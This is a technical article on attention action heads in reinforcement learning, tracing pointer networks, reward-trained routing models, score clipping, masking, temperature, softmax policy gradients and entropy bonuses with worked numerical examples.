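# Attention scores as action choices in reinforcement learning

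## Attention, policies and the first pointer networks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. In many problems the agent must pick one item from a list, such as the next city on a route, a unit to command in a strategy game, a chess move, or a place on a screen to click. An attention action head, or pointer head, is an output layer that scores every item on the list, using the same arithmetic as attention in neural networks. The agent picks according to those scores.

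In an attention action head, the attention weights are the probabilities of the actions. Most attention in neural networks uses nearly the same arithmetic, but its weights set how much of each input goes into the next layer, and the agent never acts on them directly.

The idea dates from 2015 and began outside reinforcement learning, in work on geometry problems with known answers. Reward came in a year later.

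### Choosing among discrete actions

At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. Its policy, written π(a | s), gives each available action a probability in that state. The goal, as Murphy formulates it in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Each of the discrete things the agent can choose at a step is an option. (Hierarchical reinforcement learning uses the same word for a multi-step skill, which is not the meaning here.)

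A neural network does not produce probabilities straight away. For discrete actions, as *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) notes, its outputs are logits, meaning unnormalised scores, one per action. If z(a) is the score of action a, the softmax function turns the scores into a policy:

π(a | s) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum running over every available action b.

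The softmax takes the exponential of each score, which makes every number positive, and divides by the total so that they sum to one. Three actions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same policy.

Training has to work out which way to move the scores. The trouble, as Santana explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), is that the reward depends on how the environment responds, and the agent has no formula for the environment that it could differentiate. The policy gradient theorem gets around this. In the form most useful here it reads:

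∇J(θ) ∝ E[ A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

- θ stands for all the adjustable parameters of the network, and J(θ) for the expected total reward when the agent follows the policy those parameters define.
- ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a change of θ raises a quantity fastest, and ∝ means "proportional to".
- E is an average over the states the agent visits and the actions it samples there.
- A(s, a) is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. It equals the action value Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking a and then following the policy, minus V(s), the expected total reward from s under the policy.

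The term ∇ log π(a | s) points towards parameters that make the action taken more probable. The parameters move in that direction when the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative. To estimate the average, the agent only has to act and record its rewards repeatedly.

Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, the classic algorithm of this family, in 1992. It uses the total reward the agent collected in place of an exact action value. This total varies widely between episodes, so the gradient estimates are noisy. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average total for the state, often reduces the noise. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the action probabilities in a state always sum to one, so multiplying ∇ log π by the same number for every action gives an average of zero.

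The convergence guarantees for policy gradient methods depend on the policy's form. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a theorem that softmax policy gradient, with a small enough step size, converges to the optimal policy when a table holds a separate logit for every state and action. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so it does not meet this condition. For REINFORCE with a general differentiable policy, Santana guarantees convergence only to a local optimum, under conditions on the step size.

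### What an attention layer computes

The standard vocabulary comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer. In an attention layer, a query vector represents the information needed at the current step. Each item has a key vector and a value vector, which holds the content the item contributes to the result. (A value vector is unrelated to an action value.) The layer scores each key against the query, applies softmax to get one attention weight per item, and adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

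For a query of (2, 1) and three items with keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2), multiplying matching components and adding gives dot products of 2, 1 and 0. These are the scores from the softmax example, so the weights are again about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), the layer's output is roughly (7.55, 3.35). This output is a blend of the three value vectors, mostly the first, and matches none of them.

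The example leaves out a scaling step. Vaswani and colleagues divide each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in the key, because vectors with more entries tend to give larger dot products, and large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish. The first pointer networks used an older scoring method, additive attention, which passes the query and the key through a small neural network with one hidden layer.

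### The fixed output layer

An ordinary output layer scores actions without keys. The network condenses the state into a vector h and multiplies it by a matrix with one row of parameters for each action, so the score of action 7 is the dot product of row 7 with h. This suits a game controller because the buttons stay the same from one game to the next, and training can make each row reflect what its button is good for.

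When the choices are cities in a list, a matrix with 20 rows can't score a twenty-first city. Row 7 applies to whichever city is seventh in the list, and that city changes from one problem to the next. Any information that links the row to the current seventh city has to come through h.

In *Pointer Networks*, Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) describe the length problem in the sequence-to-sequence models of the time, in which one recurrent network reads an input sequence and another writes an output sequence. When the outputs are positions in the input, the output layer must be as long as the input, so each length n needs a separate model. They considered having the network output the coordinates of the chosen point instead, but those coordinates might not match any input point, and they expected the predictions to become less precise over long sequences.

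### Keeping the weights as the output

Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had already introduced attention in 2014 to improve machine translation. It let the decoder, the network that writes the translation, draw on every word of the source sentence. *Self-Attention* (2018) describes their design in later terms, with the decoder's state as the query and the states of the encoder, the network that reads the source sentence, as both keys and value vectors.

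Vinyals and colleagues added this kind of attention to a network that had to find the convex hull of a set of points, meaning the points that form its outer boundary. Without attention, accuracy had dropped when hull points came late in the input, and adding attention helped a great deal. They then examined the attention weights and found attention "pointing" at the correct answer in the input. Since the weights already identified the answer, the network did not need the layers after them.

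In the resulting network the encoder reads the points one at a time and produces a vector eⱼ for each point j. The decoder holds a vector d that carries the input and the choices so far. The score of point j is

uⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W₁eⱼ + W₂d)

where the vector v and the matrices W₁ and W₂ are learned parameters (v, in spite of its letter, is not a value vector). Up to here this is the older additive attention. The older model would next apply softmax, mix the vectors eⱼ by their weights, join the mixture to d and predict from the two together. The pointer network applies softmax and stops: the weight on point j is the probability of choosing point j. The coordinates of the chosen point then go into the decoder as its next input. In the small example above, stopping at the weights would mean choosing the first item with probability 0.67, and the three value vectors would never enter the calculation.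 Vinyals and colleagues themselves called the change an "extension (or rather reduction)" of the attention model.

The same v, W₁ and W₂ score every point. With encoder and decoder vectors of 512 numbers, which the paper describes as typical, they contain about 525,000 parameters in total, whether the list holds 5 points or 500. However, each choice requires a score for every item, so the computing time for a full sequence grows with the square of its length.

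Vinyals and colleagues trained the network on three geometric tasks, with points scattered at random in a square:

- The convex hull.
- The Delaunay triangulation, which divides the set into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners.
- The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city once.

"Pointer Networks" used only supervised training, on a million generated pairs of problems and solutions. Training raised the probability of the listed answer at each step, which required a single convention for writing each answer. A convex hull is the same polygon whichever corner comes first, so the paper always listed the corners counter-clockwise from the point with the lowest index. For triangulations, it sorted the triangles, and the models performed worse without the sorting.

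Given 50 points, the plain sequence-to-sequence network found the exact convex hull in 1.9% of cases, the version with ordinary attention in 38.9%, and the pointer network in 72.6%. One pointer network trained on sets of 5 to 50 points could also run on larger sets, which the other two could not. It found the exact hull for 50.3% of sets of 100 points and 1.3% of sets of 500. A single wrong corner counts as failure, and at 500 points its polygons still covered 99.2% of the true area. Triangulation was harder, with an accuracy of 80.7% for 5 points and 22.6% for 10, and no fully correct triangulations for 50. The pointer removes the limit on the length of the list, but how well the network chose from longer lists depended heavily on the task.

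The scores alone also did not keep the network from visiting a city twice or leaving one out. In the conference version of the paper, Vinyals and colleagues report that under 1% of unconstrained tours were invalid for up to 20 cities, the largest size in training, but 35% were invalid at 30 cities and 98% at 40. They restricted the search to valid tours. Later heads usually mask unavailable options inside the softmax.

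### From example solutions to reward

A network trained this way needs an existing solver to imitate. For the travelling salesman problem, Vinyals and colleagues computed exact answers for up to 20 cities with an algorithm whose running time grows as 2ⁿn². For more cities, they trained the network on tours from approximate algorithms, and its results depended on which algorithm they used. At 50 cities, the network's average tour was 6.42 units long after training on the weakest algorithm's tours and 6.09 after training on the strongest's.

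Bello, Pham and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, kept the pointer network but trained it without example solutions. They objected that the quality of the labels limits the model, that good labels are hard to get and may be unobtainable for a new kind of problem, and that the goal is to find a short tour, not to copy another algorithm's. A tour's length is easy to measure even when the best tour is hard to find, so they used the negative of the length as the reward and treated the pointer network as a policy that chooses among the cities.

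Training needs only random maps. For each map, the network samples a complete tour, city by city, from its own probabilities. The program compares the tour's length with a baseline, the expected tour length for that map. Training then makes the tour more probable if it is shorter than the baseline and less probable if it is longer, as in the policy gradient formula.

The probability of a tour is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The update for every choice is therefore scaled by the same number, the difference between the tour's length and the expected length. Suppose the expected length for a map of 100 cities is 8.3 and the sampled tour measures 8.0. The update then favours every choice in the tour, including the poor ones. Training can distinguish good choices from poor ones only over many sampled tours.

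This makes the baseline important. A simple one, the running average of tour lengths over all maps, was enough to beat a standard heuristic. But on a difficult map even the best possible tour may be longer than that average, and training would then discourage it. Bello and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a critic, to predict the expected tour length for each map. The difference between the critic's prediction and the measured length estimates the advantage.

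Reward training produced shorter tours than supervised training on larger maps. At 100 cities, the reward-trained network's tours averaged 8.30 when it always took the most probable next city, against 10.81 for a supervised pointer network and 7.77 for the optimum. At 50 cities, the reward-trained network averaged 5.95 and the supervised one 6.09. At 20, they were nearly equal (3.89 and 3.88). The comparison is imperfect, though. The supervised results for 20 and 50 cities come from the 2015 paper, which used only approximate solutions as training examples at 50 cities. The supervised result for 100 cities comes from Bello and colleagues' own training, which they report did not match the 2015 results, so the gap at 100 may overstate what reward contributed.

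Training with reward instead of labels also changed what counts as a right choice. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) gives the label for each pointing step in supervised training as one difference between pointer networks and ordinary attention. With reward there is no such label, and a choice is judged only by the length of the resulting tour.

These first systems could not compete with existing route-planning software. In the version they submitted for review, Bello and colleagues reported that their best method was five orders of magnitude slower than the leading specialised solvers. Both papers used recurrent networks and predate the Transformer, but the 2016 network already contained both kinds of attention. Before scoring the cities, it could take what Bello and colleagues called a glimpse, an ordinary attention step that mixed the city vectors into a new query.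 It then chose the next city using only the scores computed from that query.

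## How an attention score becomes an action probability

*Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) replaced the pointer network's recurrent layers with Transformer layers to solve routing problems. RL4CO, a software library for such problems, still includes a ready-made version of this design with the same main settings, documented in *Constructive Autoregressive Methods*. The travelling salesman version includes every step of an attention action head.

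### From options to scores

The model first encodes each option, which here is a city. A learned linear map turns the city's two coordinates into a vector of 128 numbers, and three attention layers then add information about the other cities, producing one vector hᵢ for each city i. The encoder includes these layers because a city's merit as the next stop depends on where the other cities are. Kool and colleagues tested different numbers of layers on maps of 20 cities. The tours were about 10.5% longer than the best possible with no attention layers in the encoder, about 1% longer with one, and about 0.3% longer with three.

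The second step is to form a query from the state. Partway through a tour, the remaining task is to travel from the current city through all the unvisited ones and back to the start. The network therefore joins three vectors: the average of all the city vectors, the vector of the current city and the vector of the first city. Before the first choice there is no current or first city, so learned placeholder vectors take their places. An ordinary attention layer then mixes in information from the unvisited cities, like the glimpse in the 2016 network. If g is the resulting vector, two learned matrices produce the query and the keys:

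q = W_Q g and kᵢ = W_K hᵢ

The head can now score each city by comparing its key with the query:

uᵢ = qᵀkᵢ / √d

where d is the number of entries in a key, here 128. The older additive form, vᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂g), would also give one number per city. Its tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1, so the score can never exceed the sum of the absolute values in v. A dot product has no such limit. In both forms the city vectors stay the same throughout a tour, so the network encodes the map once and afterwards computes only a new query and new scores for each choice.

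### Clipping, masking and softmax

Kool and colleagues then limit the scores, remove the unavailable cities and apply softmax:

zᵢ = C · tanh(uᵢ) if city i is available, and −∞ if it is not

π(i | s) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

They set C to 10, following Bello and colleagues, which is also the default in RL4CO. Clipping keeps every available score between −10 and 10, so no available option can have a probability of exactly zero. It also limits how much probability the head can give one option when there are very many. Bello and colleagues found that clipping helped exploration but improved their tours only marginally.

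Clipping scores with 10 · tanh(u) also makes small scores about ten times larger, because tanh(u) is almost equal to u near zero. This can make the policy much more decisive. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 9.64, 7.62 and 0, and their probabilities change from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to about 0.883, 0.117 and 0.00006. Training can hardly move a score that is close to the limit, because the slope of 10 · tanh(u) falls from 10 at u = 0 to about 0.7 at u = 2 and about 0.1 at u = 3.

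The mask has to come after the clip. The tanh of −∞ is −1, so in the opposite order a visited city would get a score of −10 and a small chance of a second visit. With the mask last, the visited city's score stays at −∞, exp(−∞) is zero, and the softmax divides all the probability among the remaining cities. A program that processes several problems together can use the same mask for lists of unequal length by filling the shorter lists with dummy entries and masking them.

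### Sampling and temperature

During training the agent samples from these probabilities, because it also has to try less probable options. In testing it usually takes the most probable option, which is also the default in RL4CO. The chosen city becomes the current city, the mask removes it from the list, and the head forms a new query for the next choice.

Dividing each score zᵢ by a temperature T before the softmax controls how widely the agent samples. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, while a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, the agent almost always chooses the action with the highest score.

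Bello and colleagues trained at a temperature of T = 1, then raised it when sampling many tours for each map and keeping the shortest. The best temperatures were 2.0 for 20 cities, 2.2 for 50 and 1.5 for 100. The benefit depended on the number of samples. On maps of 100 cities, the tuned temperature lengthened the average best tour from 8.05 to 8.09 with 128 samples per map, but shortened it from 7.89 to 7.88 with 1.28 million.

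### Doing nothing, and choosing several options

Sometimes the right choice is none of the options on the list. Leiva-Vélez, Quiros and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, a system that points sensors at satellites, add a "hold" action that leaves a sensor's current aim unchanged. There is no satellite to supply a key for it, so the network computes its score from the state vector h alone:

z(hold) = wᵀh + b

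where w and b are learned. This score enters the same softmax as the satellites' scores, and its probability therefore depends on how many satellites are on the list. With a hold score of 1 and every satellite at 0, the agent holds 48% of the time when there are 3 satellites and 8% when there are 30. Training has to make the state vector reflect the length of the list if the agent should hold equally often in both cases.

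Other actions involve choosing several options at once. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player can give a repair order to any group of their units. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) represents this part of the action by marking whether each of the agent's units takes part.

The simplest way to fill in the marks is to give each unit its own yes-or-no probability. *TStarBot-X* (2020) tried this and found that the agent often left out a few units that belonged in the group. Even if each of ten units has an independent 95% chance of selection, the agent selects all ten only about 60% of the time. *TStarBot-X* then switched to selecting units one at a time, as DeepMind's StarCraft II agent AlphaStar had done. *TacticCraft* (2025) also combines attention scores over units with sequential selection.

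In sequential selection, the head picks one unit, masks it, updates the query to include the choice and scores the remaining units again. The list contains an extra "end" option with a learned score or key, and selection stops when the agent picks it. The log-probability of the whole action is the sum of the log-probabilities of the picks, including the final "end", so training works as it does for a tour. The agent can select the same group of units, such as A and B, in either order. The probability of the group is the sum over both orders, but the usual update raises or lowers the probability of only the sampled order.

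### The training signal

The policy gradient formula needs ∇ log π(a | s), the direction that makes the sampled action more probable. For a softmax this has a short form. Taking the logarithm of the policy gives

log π(a) = z(a) − log Σ exp(zⱼ)

Now consider a small increase in the score of option i. The first term changes only if i is the sampled option a, and then at a rate of 1. The second term changes at a rate of exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), which is π(i). The derivative is therefore

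∂ log π(a) / ∂zᵢ = 1[i = a] − π(i)

where 1[i = a] equals 1 for the sampled option and 0 for every other. The advantage A multiplies this derivative to give the push on each score.

Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the agent samples the second option, and its advantage is +1. The table shows the result of updating the scores with one step of size 1, which is far larger than a real training step.

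| | Option 1 | Option 2 (sampled) | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Push on the score | −0.665 | +0.755 | −0.090 |
| Score after | 1.335 | 1.755 | −0.090 |
| Probability after | 0.362 | 0.551 | 0.087 |

The three pushes add up to zero. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) shows that this always holds, so an update changes the scores relative to one another but not their sum. The sampled option's push is 1 − π(a), which is large for an improbable choice and close to zero for a near-certain one. Most of the downward push falls on the option that was most probable before the update.

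With an advantage of −1, every score update changes sign. The scores become 2.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the probabilities 0.858, 0.076 and 0.065. The first option gains all the probability that the second loses, plus a little from the third. The third option's score rises, but its probability falls because the first option's score rises much more. Penalising one poor choice can therefore make the most likely option even more likely, without any evidence that it is good.

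In an attention head the scores come from a query and keys, and the push passes on to both. For a scaled dot product without clipping, the gradients of A · log π(a) are:

- for key i: A (1[i = a] − π(i)) q / √d
- for the query: A (k(a) − k̄) / √d, where k̄ is the average of all the keys weighted by their probabilities.

When the advantage is positive, the gradient update moves the sampled option's key in the direction of the query and every other key in the opposite direction. It also moves the query towards the sampled key and away from the average key. Clipping the scores with C · tanh multiplies each key's update by the slope of that function at the key's score. The query's update is a sum with one term per key, and each term is multiplied by the same factor as that key's update.

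The earlier example with the query (2, 1) and the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2) gives these same scores without the division by √d. When the agent samples the second option with an advantage of +1, the push on its key is 0.755 times the query, or about (1.51, 0.76). The push on the first key is about (−1.33, −0.67), and on the third about (−0.18, −0.09). The push on the query is the second key minus the probability-weighted average key, which is about (0.58, 0.42), so it is about (−0.58, 0.58).

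After a step of size 0.1 on the query and all the keys, the probabilities are about 0.486, 0.404 and 0.110. The third option's probability rose although training pushed its key away from the query, because the query moved in a direction that aligns more closely with the third key, (−1, 2), than with the second. An update for one option can therefore raise the probability of another option with a similar key.

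In real attention heads, all the keys come from the same matrix W_K rather than being free parameters. The gradient of W_K depends on the difference between the sampled option's vector h(a) and the probability-weighted average of all the option vectors. Training adjusts the matrix to favour whatever distinguishes the sampled option from this average. The encoder that produced the vectors also receives a gradient.

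Training also requires an estimate of the advantage, for which Bello and colleagues trained a critic. Kool and colleagues instead ran a frozen copy of the best policy so far on the same map, always choosing its most probable city, and used the length of the copy's tour as the baseline. They replaced the copy only when the current policy beat it by a statistically significant margin on 10,000 separate maps. In one pair of runs on 20 cities, tours were 0.34% longer than the optimum with the frozen copy and 0.96% longer with a critic. Using the copy increased training time by about 25%.

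### Gradients through a mask

Masking affects training as well as action selection. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) give an example with four equally scored actions. Without a mask, each action has a probability of 0.25, and sampling the first with a return of +1 produces gradients with respect to the scores of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If the third action is invalid and masked, the other three each have a probability of 0.33, and the gradients become 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the masked score gets no update from this sample. Huang and Ontañón also prove that the result is a true policy gradient. The mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, so the masked policy is still a differentiable function of its parameters and the policy gradient theorem applies.

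They tested masking in μRTS, a small strategy game in which the agent had to harvest resources. Its network selected units by their position on the map, with one output for every square, so it did not use an attention head, but the masked softmax was the same. On the largest map, 24 by 24 squares, only 2 of the 576 squares usually held a unit that the agent could command. Huang and Ontañón compared four ways of dealing with the rest:

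- With masking, the agents averaged a reward of 40 on every map size.
- With a penalty for invalid choices in place of a mask, the best setting reached 40 on the smallest map, 4 by 4 squares. No setting averaged more than 1 on any larger map.
- Some agents sampled from the masked probabilities but computed the gradient from the unmasked ones. They reached 38.5 on the largest map and took 49% of the training steps to solve the task, against 18% with correct masking.
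- Some agents trained with a mask and then played without it. On the largest map their reward fell to about 17, and they selected an invalid unit about 150 times in games of at most 200 steps.

The third result also applies to temperature and clipping. A program should apply the same changes to the scores when it computes log π(a) as it does before sampling. Otherwise, it computes the gradient for a different policy from the one that chose the action.

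The fourth result is that a masked action's own failures never lower its score, because the score receives no gradient. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), which assigns jobs to machines, notes that training penalizes a valid action with a negative advantage more than an invalid one. In an attention head, the masked score can still drift, since updates for the available options change the matrices that produce every key, but nothing steers that drift towards avoiding the invalid choice.

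### Why unlikely options recover slowly

When the agent samples an option that has a probability of 0.001, the push on its score is 0.999 times the advantage. This happens only about once in a thousand choices. Averaged over everything the agent might sample in a state, the push on option i is

π(i) · A(i)

because the upward and downward pushes from the other options cancel. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the general form, which also multiplies by how often the agent visits the state. An excellent option with a probability of 0.001 therefore gains as slowly, on average, as an option at 0.1 with a hundredth of its advantage. Sampling adds a further danger. The few trials of a rare option may happen to come with a poor estimate of its advantage, for instance because the agent made bad choices later in the same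 tour.

Recovery can be slow even without this bad luck. Mei and colleagues computed exact gradients for a problem with one state and three actions, whose rewards were 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy came close to the best action within 100 steps when the starting probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, but it took more than 7,000 steps to escape from the second-best action when they were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94.

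The formula shows how learning goes wrong from the second start. The average reward is 0.149, so the best action has a larger advantage than the second-best, 0.851 against 0.751. But the second-best action is five times as probable, so its average push is more than four times as strong (0.038 against 0.009), and it replaces the worst action as the most probable choice before the best action can. By then the average reward is close to 0.9, and the best action's push is its very small probability multiplied by an advantage of only about 0.1.

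Mei and colleagues proved that with exact gradients and a table of separate scores for every state and action, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. In the one-state case, the bound contains the factor 1/c², where c is the lowest probability the best action has during training. If c is 0.001, this factor is a million. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems with many states in which the number of steps needed grows at least as fast as the number of states raised to a power that is itself exponential in the planning horizon. They assumed exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy, so better sampling alone would not remove the difficulty.

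These results concern tables of independent scores. An attention head uses the same parameters on every map, so training on one map can raise the score of a neglected option on another, as the example with the third key suggests. Sharing parameters can also lower the score of a good option that resembles bad ones.

### What an entropy bonus does

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

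H = −Σ π(i) log π(i)

The entropy H is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. An entropy bonus adds τH to the training objective, where τ sets the bonus's strength. Mei and colleagues call τ a temperature, but it changes the objective, whereas the sampling temperature T changes only how the agent draws an action from scores it has already computed.

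Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, give the derivative of the entropy with respect to each score:

∂H / ∂zᵢ = π(i) (−log π(i) − H)

The surprisal of option i is −log π(i), which is large for improbable options. Entropy is the average surprisal, so the bonus raises the scores of options that are more surprising than average and lowers the rest. For the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the entropy is 0.832 and the pushes on the scores are −0.283τ, +0.141τ and +0.142τ.

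The factor π(i) appears here too, so the bonus is also weak for an option that has almost vanished. With two options at 0.999 and 0.001, the push on the rare one is about 0.007τ. At τ = 0.01 this is 0.00007, far below the average push of 0.001 that an advantage of 1 would produce. The bonus works best at preventing an option's probability from getting this low. As the probability falls, the option's surprisal grows, so for any τ above zero, the bonus outweighs a given negative advantage once the probability is low enough.

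In a problem with one state, the best policy under the bonus is softmax(r/τ), where r holds the rewards. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and τ = 0.1, this policy chooses the best action 73% of the time and the second-best 27%. At τ = 0.01, it chooses the best action more than 99.99% of the time. A strong bonus keeps the agent trying alternatives, but even the best policy under it sometimes chooses worse actions. To remedy this, Mei and colleagues discuss switching the bonus off after a first phase of training or reducing it gradually.

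They also proved that, with exact gradients, the bonus makes the distance from the regularised optimum shrink exponentially with the number of steps, t. Without it, no step size up to 1 can make learning converge faster than 1/t. The usual explanation that entropy encourages exploration cannot account for this gain, because exact gradients leave nothing to discover by sampling. The bonus is also a crude tool for exploration, because it treats an option the agent has tried a thousand times the same as an equally improbable one it has never tried. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends the exponential rate beyond tables of separate scores.

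An exponential rate can still be slow if its constant is tiny. In *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026) note that large parts of the objective stay nearly flat even with the bonus, and that the known guarantees for softmax with entropy remain exponential in the size of the problem. They replace the softmax with a related function based on Tsallis entropy and add a matching bonus. For tables of scores, this reduces the guaranteed number of samples from exponential to polynomial. The same replacement is possible at the output of an attention head, but the derivative would no longer be 1[i = a] − π(i).

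Without enough protection, training tends to reduce the policy's entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rewarding a probable action sharpens the policy, while rewarding an improbable one flattens it. In the worked example, rewarding the second option raised the entropy from 0.832 to 0.909, and rewarding the first would have lowered it. Luo and colleagues show that these effects cancel on average if advantages are unrelated to probabilities. In practice, successful attempts consist mostly of probable choices, so the policy sharpens overall. Improbable choices then become even rarer, leaving fewer chances to reverse the trend.

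The evidence for this loop comes from language models, which choose each next word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary with a softmax. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which point the agent had stopped exploring. Luo and colleagues counter the decline by giving extra weight to improbable choices in successful attempts whenever the entropy drops below a target, rather than by adding a bonus term. The softmax algebra is the same for an attention head, but how fast its entropy falls will depend on the options and the rewards.

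### Order and number of options

Reordering the options need not change any option's probability. Each score depends on the query and on that option's own key, and the sum in the softmax is the same in any order. If the first and third options in the worked example trade places, the list of probabilities changes from 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 to 0.090, 0.245, 0.665.

This requires an encoder that gives each option the same vector wherever it appears in the list, and a query that does not depend on the list's order. Attention layers meet the first condition if the network adds no positional encoding, the signal a Transformer normally uses to mark each item's place in a sequence. Kool and colleagues left it out, and Leiva-Vélez and colleagues did so for the same reason. The query in Kool and colleagues' model meets the second condition because it combines an average, which is the same in any order,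 with the current and first cities, which the tour determines.

The earlier pointer networks lacked this property, although they had the same kind of output. Their recurrent encoders processed the cities one after another, so each city's vector depended on the cities before it. When searching for a good tour on a single map, Bello and colleagues used this dependence by shuffling the cities before each pass, which varied the sampled tours and greatly improved the results.

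The number of parameters does not depend on the number of options, as in the first pointer networks. With vectors of 128 numbers, W_Q and W_K in the final scoring step have 16,384 parameters each, and the clip, mask and softmax have none. A fixed output layer would need 128 more parameters for each additional city.

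## Attention that chooses and attention that only reads

Most networks that compute softmax attention scores use them only to mix information, and later layers turn the mixture into an action. *Learning to predict where to look in interactive environments* (2016) describes an early case, an Atari agent with attention over parts of the screen. The attention is part of a deep Q-network that estimates the value of each control action, and the agent acts on those estimates.

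Internal attention is easy to confuse with an attention action head, partly because training moves the scores by almost the same formula in both.

### The gradient of ordinary attention

An ordinary attention layer with weights α(i) and value vectors v(i) has the output

o = Σ α(i) v(i)

Suppose training raises an objective J, which for a network trained on a loss is the loss with its sign reversed. Let g be the gradient of J with respect to o. A slightly larger α(i) adds a little more of v(i) to the output, so J changes at a rate of v(i)·g. But the weights must sum to one, and a higher score for item i takes weight from the others. The softmax derivative accounts for this:

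∂α(j) / ∂z(i) = α(j) (1[i = j] − α(i))

Multiplying by v(j)·g and summing over j gives the push on each score:

∂J / ∂z(i) = α(i) (v(i) − o)·g

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive this step by step for a single attention layer. They work with a loss, so their signs are the opposite of the ones here.

This has the same form as the average push in an action head, π(i) · A(i). Here v(i)·g takes the place of the action value, or reward, and o·g is its average under the current weights. Litman (2025) proves the same identity in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* and describes it as REINFORCE with the expected value as its baseline.

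The earlier example had weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, value vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), and an output of about (7.55, 3.35). If g is (0, 1), meaning that a larger second component of the output would help, the "rewards" v(i)·g are 0, 10 and 10, and their weighted average is 3.35. The pushes are then about −2.23, +1.63 and +0.60, which sum to zero, as they do in an action head.

REINFORCE has to estimate its expected gradient from sampled actions. Backpropagation computes the gradient for every attention score in one pass because the layer has access to all the value vectors, so internal attention needs no exploration.

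The resemblance also has limits, because v(i)·g measures the effect of slightly increasing item i's share, not the effect of choosing item i alone. Suppose the next layer requires an output of (5, 5). Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 produce it exactly, but passing on any one of the three vectors alone would miss by about 7.07. A weight of 0.5 here doesn't mean the item is the right choice half the time.

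The value vectors also change during training. For a single query, the gradient of J with respect to v(i) is α(i)g, so the value vectors of the items with the most weight move furthest in the direction that increases J. This raises v(i)·g for those items, which increases their weight further. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which value vectors become specialised for the queries that use them. An action head that chooses routes has no such loop, because training cannot change the length of the road to a city.

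Litman also proves that attention weights are the distribution that maximises the average score plus τ times the entropy, where τ divides the scores in the softmax. This is the entropy-bonus result from the previous section, softmax(r/τ), with scores in place of rewards. It holds for any softmax, so we can't use it to distinguish an action head from a layer that only mixes.

Different internal weights can even produce the same output. Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, give a condition for this, which always holds when there are at least two more items than entries in a value vector. If a fourth item with the value vector (0, 0) is added to the example, the weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) both give (5, 5). If the rest of the network receives only this output, the agent behaves identically in both cases, although different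 items get the most weight. In an action head, the two sets of weights would be two different policies. This is one reason to test internal weights separately before using them to explain a decision.

### Sampling where to look

The mixing described above is soft attention. In hard attention, the network samples one place in the input and reads only what is there, so sampling alone does not make attention an action head.

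Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, built an agent that sees an image only through a series of glimpses, small patches with a sharp centre and coarser surroundings. After each glimpse, a recurrent network updates its state. One output layer gives the centre of a Gaussian distribution, from which the agent samples the next glimpse location. A separate softmax layer gives the probabilities of the task's actions, such as the label of a handwritten digit or a move in a game.

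Backpropagation cannot pass through a sampled location, so Mnih and colleagues trained the location layer with REINFORCE. For classification, they trained the label layer on the correct labels. Six glimpses gave an error rate of 11.6% on images of 100 by 100 pixels cluttered with fragments of other digits, compared with 16.5% for a convolutional network with roughly as many parameters. They also trained the agent to play a game in which it moves a paddle left or right to catch a falling ball. The best agent caught about 85% of the balls. It had learned to follow the ball with its glimpses, although the only reward was for catching it.

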